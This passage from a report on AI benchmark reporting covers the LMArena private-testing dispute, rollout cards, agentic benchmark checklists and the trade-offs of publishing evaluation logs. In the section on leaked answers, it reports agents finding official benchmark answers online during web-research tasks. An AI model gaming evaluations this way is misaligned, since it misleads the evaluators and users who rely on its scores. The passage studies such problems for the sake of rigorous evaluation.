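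LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is stronger. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and LMArena says that the researchers chose this value arbitrarily. The paper also reports the result inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena's own analysis found a bias of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. The bias would be about 10 points for 27 versions if scaled with the e(N) values above. That is far less than 100 points, but it can still change the order of models with similar ratings.

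The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say the testing policy was undisclosed, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

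The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first short replies skipped the main point, that companies could choose the best of dozens of models and keep the other scores private. LMArena's longer response addressed that point and promised a new rule. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* later included this rule.

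The label is useful but leaves two gaps. A company that tests exactly ten models avoids the label, although by LMArena's own estimate, scaled in the same way, the best of ten equal models would gain 7 or 8 points. And if the rating combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original bias remains when the label is removed. Calculating the rating from the new votes alone would remove the bias at once, but would also widen the confidence interval.

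Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every rating permanently, including those of unreleased models, and to limit each company to perhaps three private models at a time. Arena's policy (2026), last updated on 30 April, instead addresses whether the tested model matches the released one. A company must confirm in writing that the two are the same, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.

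### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues proposed the rollout card, a standard format for publishing runs. A card is a folder of files that a reader can open without the software that produced the runs. One file describes the evaluation and contains a checksum for the other files, so that readers can detect later changes. Others record each action and its result, the tasks and how they depend on one another, and every change of status. Entries in the record of changes are permanent. To delete something, the evaluator adds an entry recording the deletion, so a failed run can't be removed without a trace.

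The card also names the rule behind each published score and includes a list of omissions, called a drops manifest. The list states which records the rule used, which it filtered out and which kinds of analysis are no longer possible from the score alone. For agents A and B, a simplified version might read:

| Score | Attempts used | Attempts left out | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
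| Successes / planned runs | 400 | 9, replaced by retries | How often the equipment failed |
| Successes / finished runs | 343 | 9 replaced, 57 that did not finish | How often an agent delivers a result |

Storing agent runs costs little compared with producing them. In the examples that Masters and colleagues released, a single answer to a multiple-choice question takes up about 1.8 kilobytes and a customer-service run about 91 kilobytes. The largest examples, from MAESTRO's teams of agents, average about 4 megabytes. At that size, all 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost $40,000 to produce, would fit in 87 gigabytes. The staff time to convert existing logs probably costs more than storage, but the paper does not measure it.

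Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't prevent evaluators from choosing a flattering metric, removing material or publishing selectively. Software can record which fields a scoring rule reads, but some entries about lost information depend on evaluators reporting it honestly. A company could evaluate ten versions, publish a flawless card for the best one and still comply fully with the format. A public list of every evaluation the company has started, with dates, would reveal the unpublished ones.

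### What reporting standards require

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) contains the most detailed checklist for agent benchmarks. Thirteen of its items concern reporting. Under these items, benchmark developers should publish their data and code, guard against leaked answers, explain what the benchmark measures, estimate the effect of known flaws, and report statistical significance and baselines. None of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked met every item, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmark's design.

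| | Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Rollout card | CONSORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planned and missing cases | Not among the reporting items | Can be counted from the records | Required for each group |
| Reasons for exclusions | Not among the reporting items | Required | Required |
| Statistical uncertainty | Required | Not required | Required |
| Individual records | Data and code, but not runs | Required, with stated exceptions | Statement of what is available |

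The checklist and the card complement each other. Developers could satisfy all thirteen reporting items while leaving out a quarter of a benchmark's runs, although another part of the checklist advises them to detect API interruptions and stop the evaluation. A complete card can still present a 2-point difference as progress when it is only noise.

The checklist asks for baselines, which readers need to interpret scores. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Without this baseline, a reader would take a score of 35% as a sign of moderate skill.

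For now, an evaluator who wants to cover all four rows has to combine these standards. The table of planned runs fills the largest gap in the checklist and is the easiest part to produce.

### Cost, confidentiality and dangerous material

Evaluators have four reasonable objections to publishing this much, and each applies to some parts of the record more than others.

Cost is mainly a problem for repeated runs. Runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $1.84 each on average, so ten rounds instead of one would have raised the total from $40,000 to about $400,000. An evaluator with a small budget can repeat only the most important comparisons and give the standard error for the rest. The table of planned runs needs no extra runs, since the harness has already recorded how each one ended.

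**Confidentiality** applies mostly to logs, which may contain customers' data, private code or details of an unreleased product. On a rollout card, the evaluator states what is missing and why, and whether the record is complete, redacted, restricted to approved readers or only a summary. Counts of timeouts and refusals reveal almost nothing about how a product works. A company may find them embarrassing, but that is a poor reason to withhold them from customers who will run into the same timeouts.

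Leaked answers are a danger because agents look for them. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent doing a web-research task found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Publishing logs of successful runs would give future agents another place to find answers. The evaluator can publish the grades immediately under coded task names and withhold the logs until the benchmark retires the tasks. Until then, outsiders can check that the totals match the grades but not whether the grades are correct, so it helps to let at least one independent group read the logs.

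**Hazardous content** may never be safe to publish. A log from a security benchmark can contain a working attack, and one from a biology benchmark can contain instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator can withhold these logs but publish how each run ended, its grade and a checksum of its log, and show the logs to a government institute or another trusted reviewer. The reviewer can use the checksums to confirm that the logs haven't changed since publication, but can check for missing runs only by comparing the number of runs received with the number planned.
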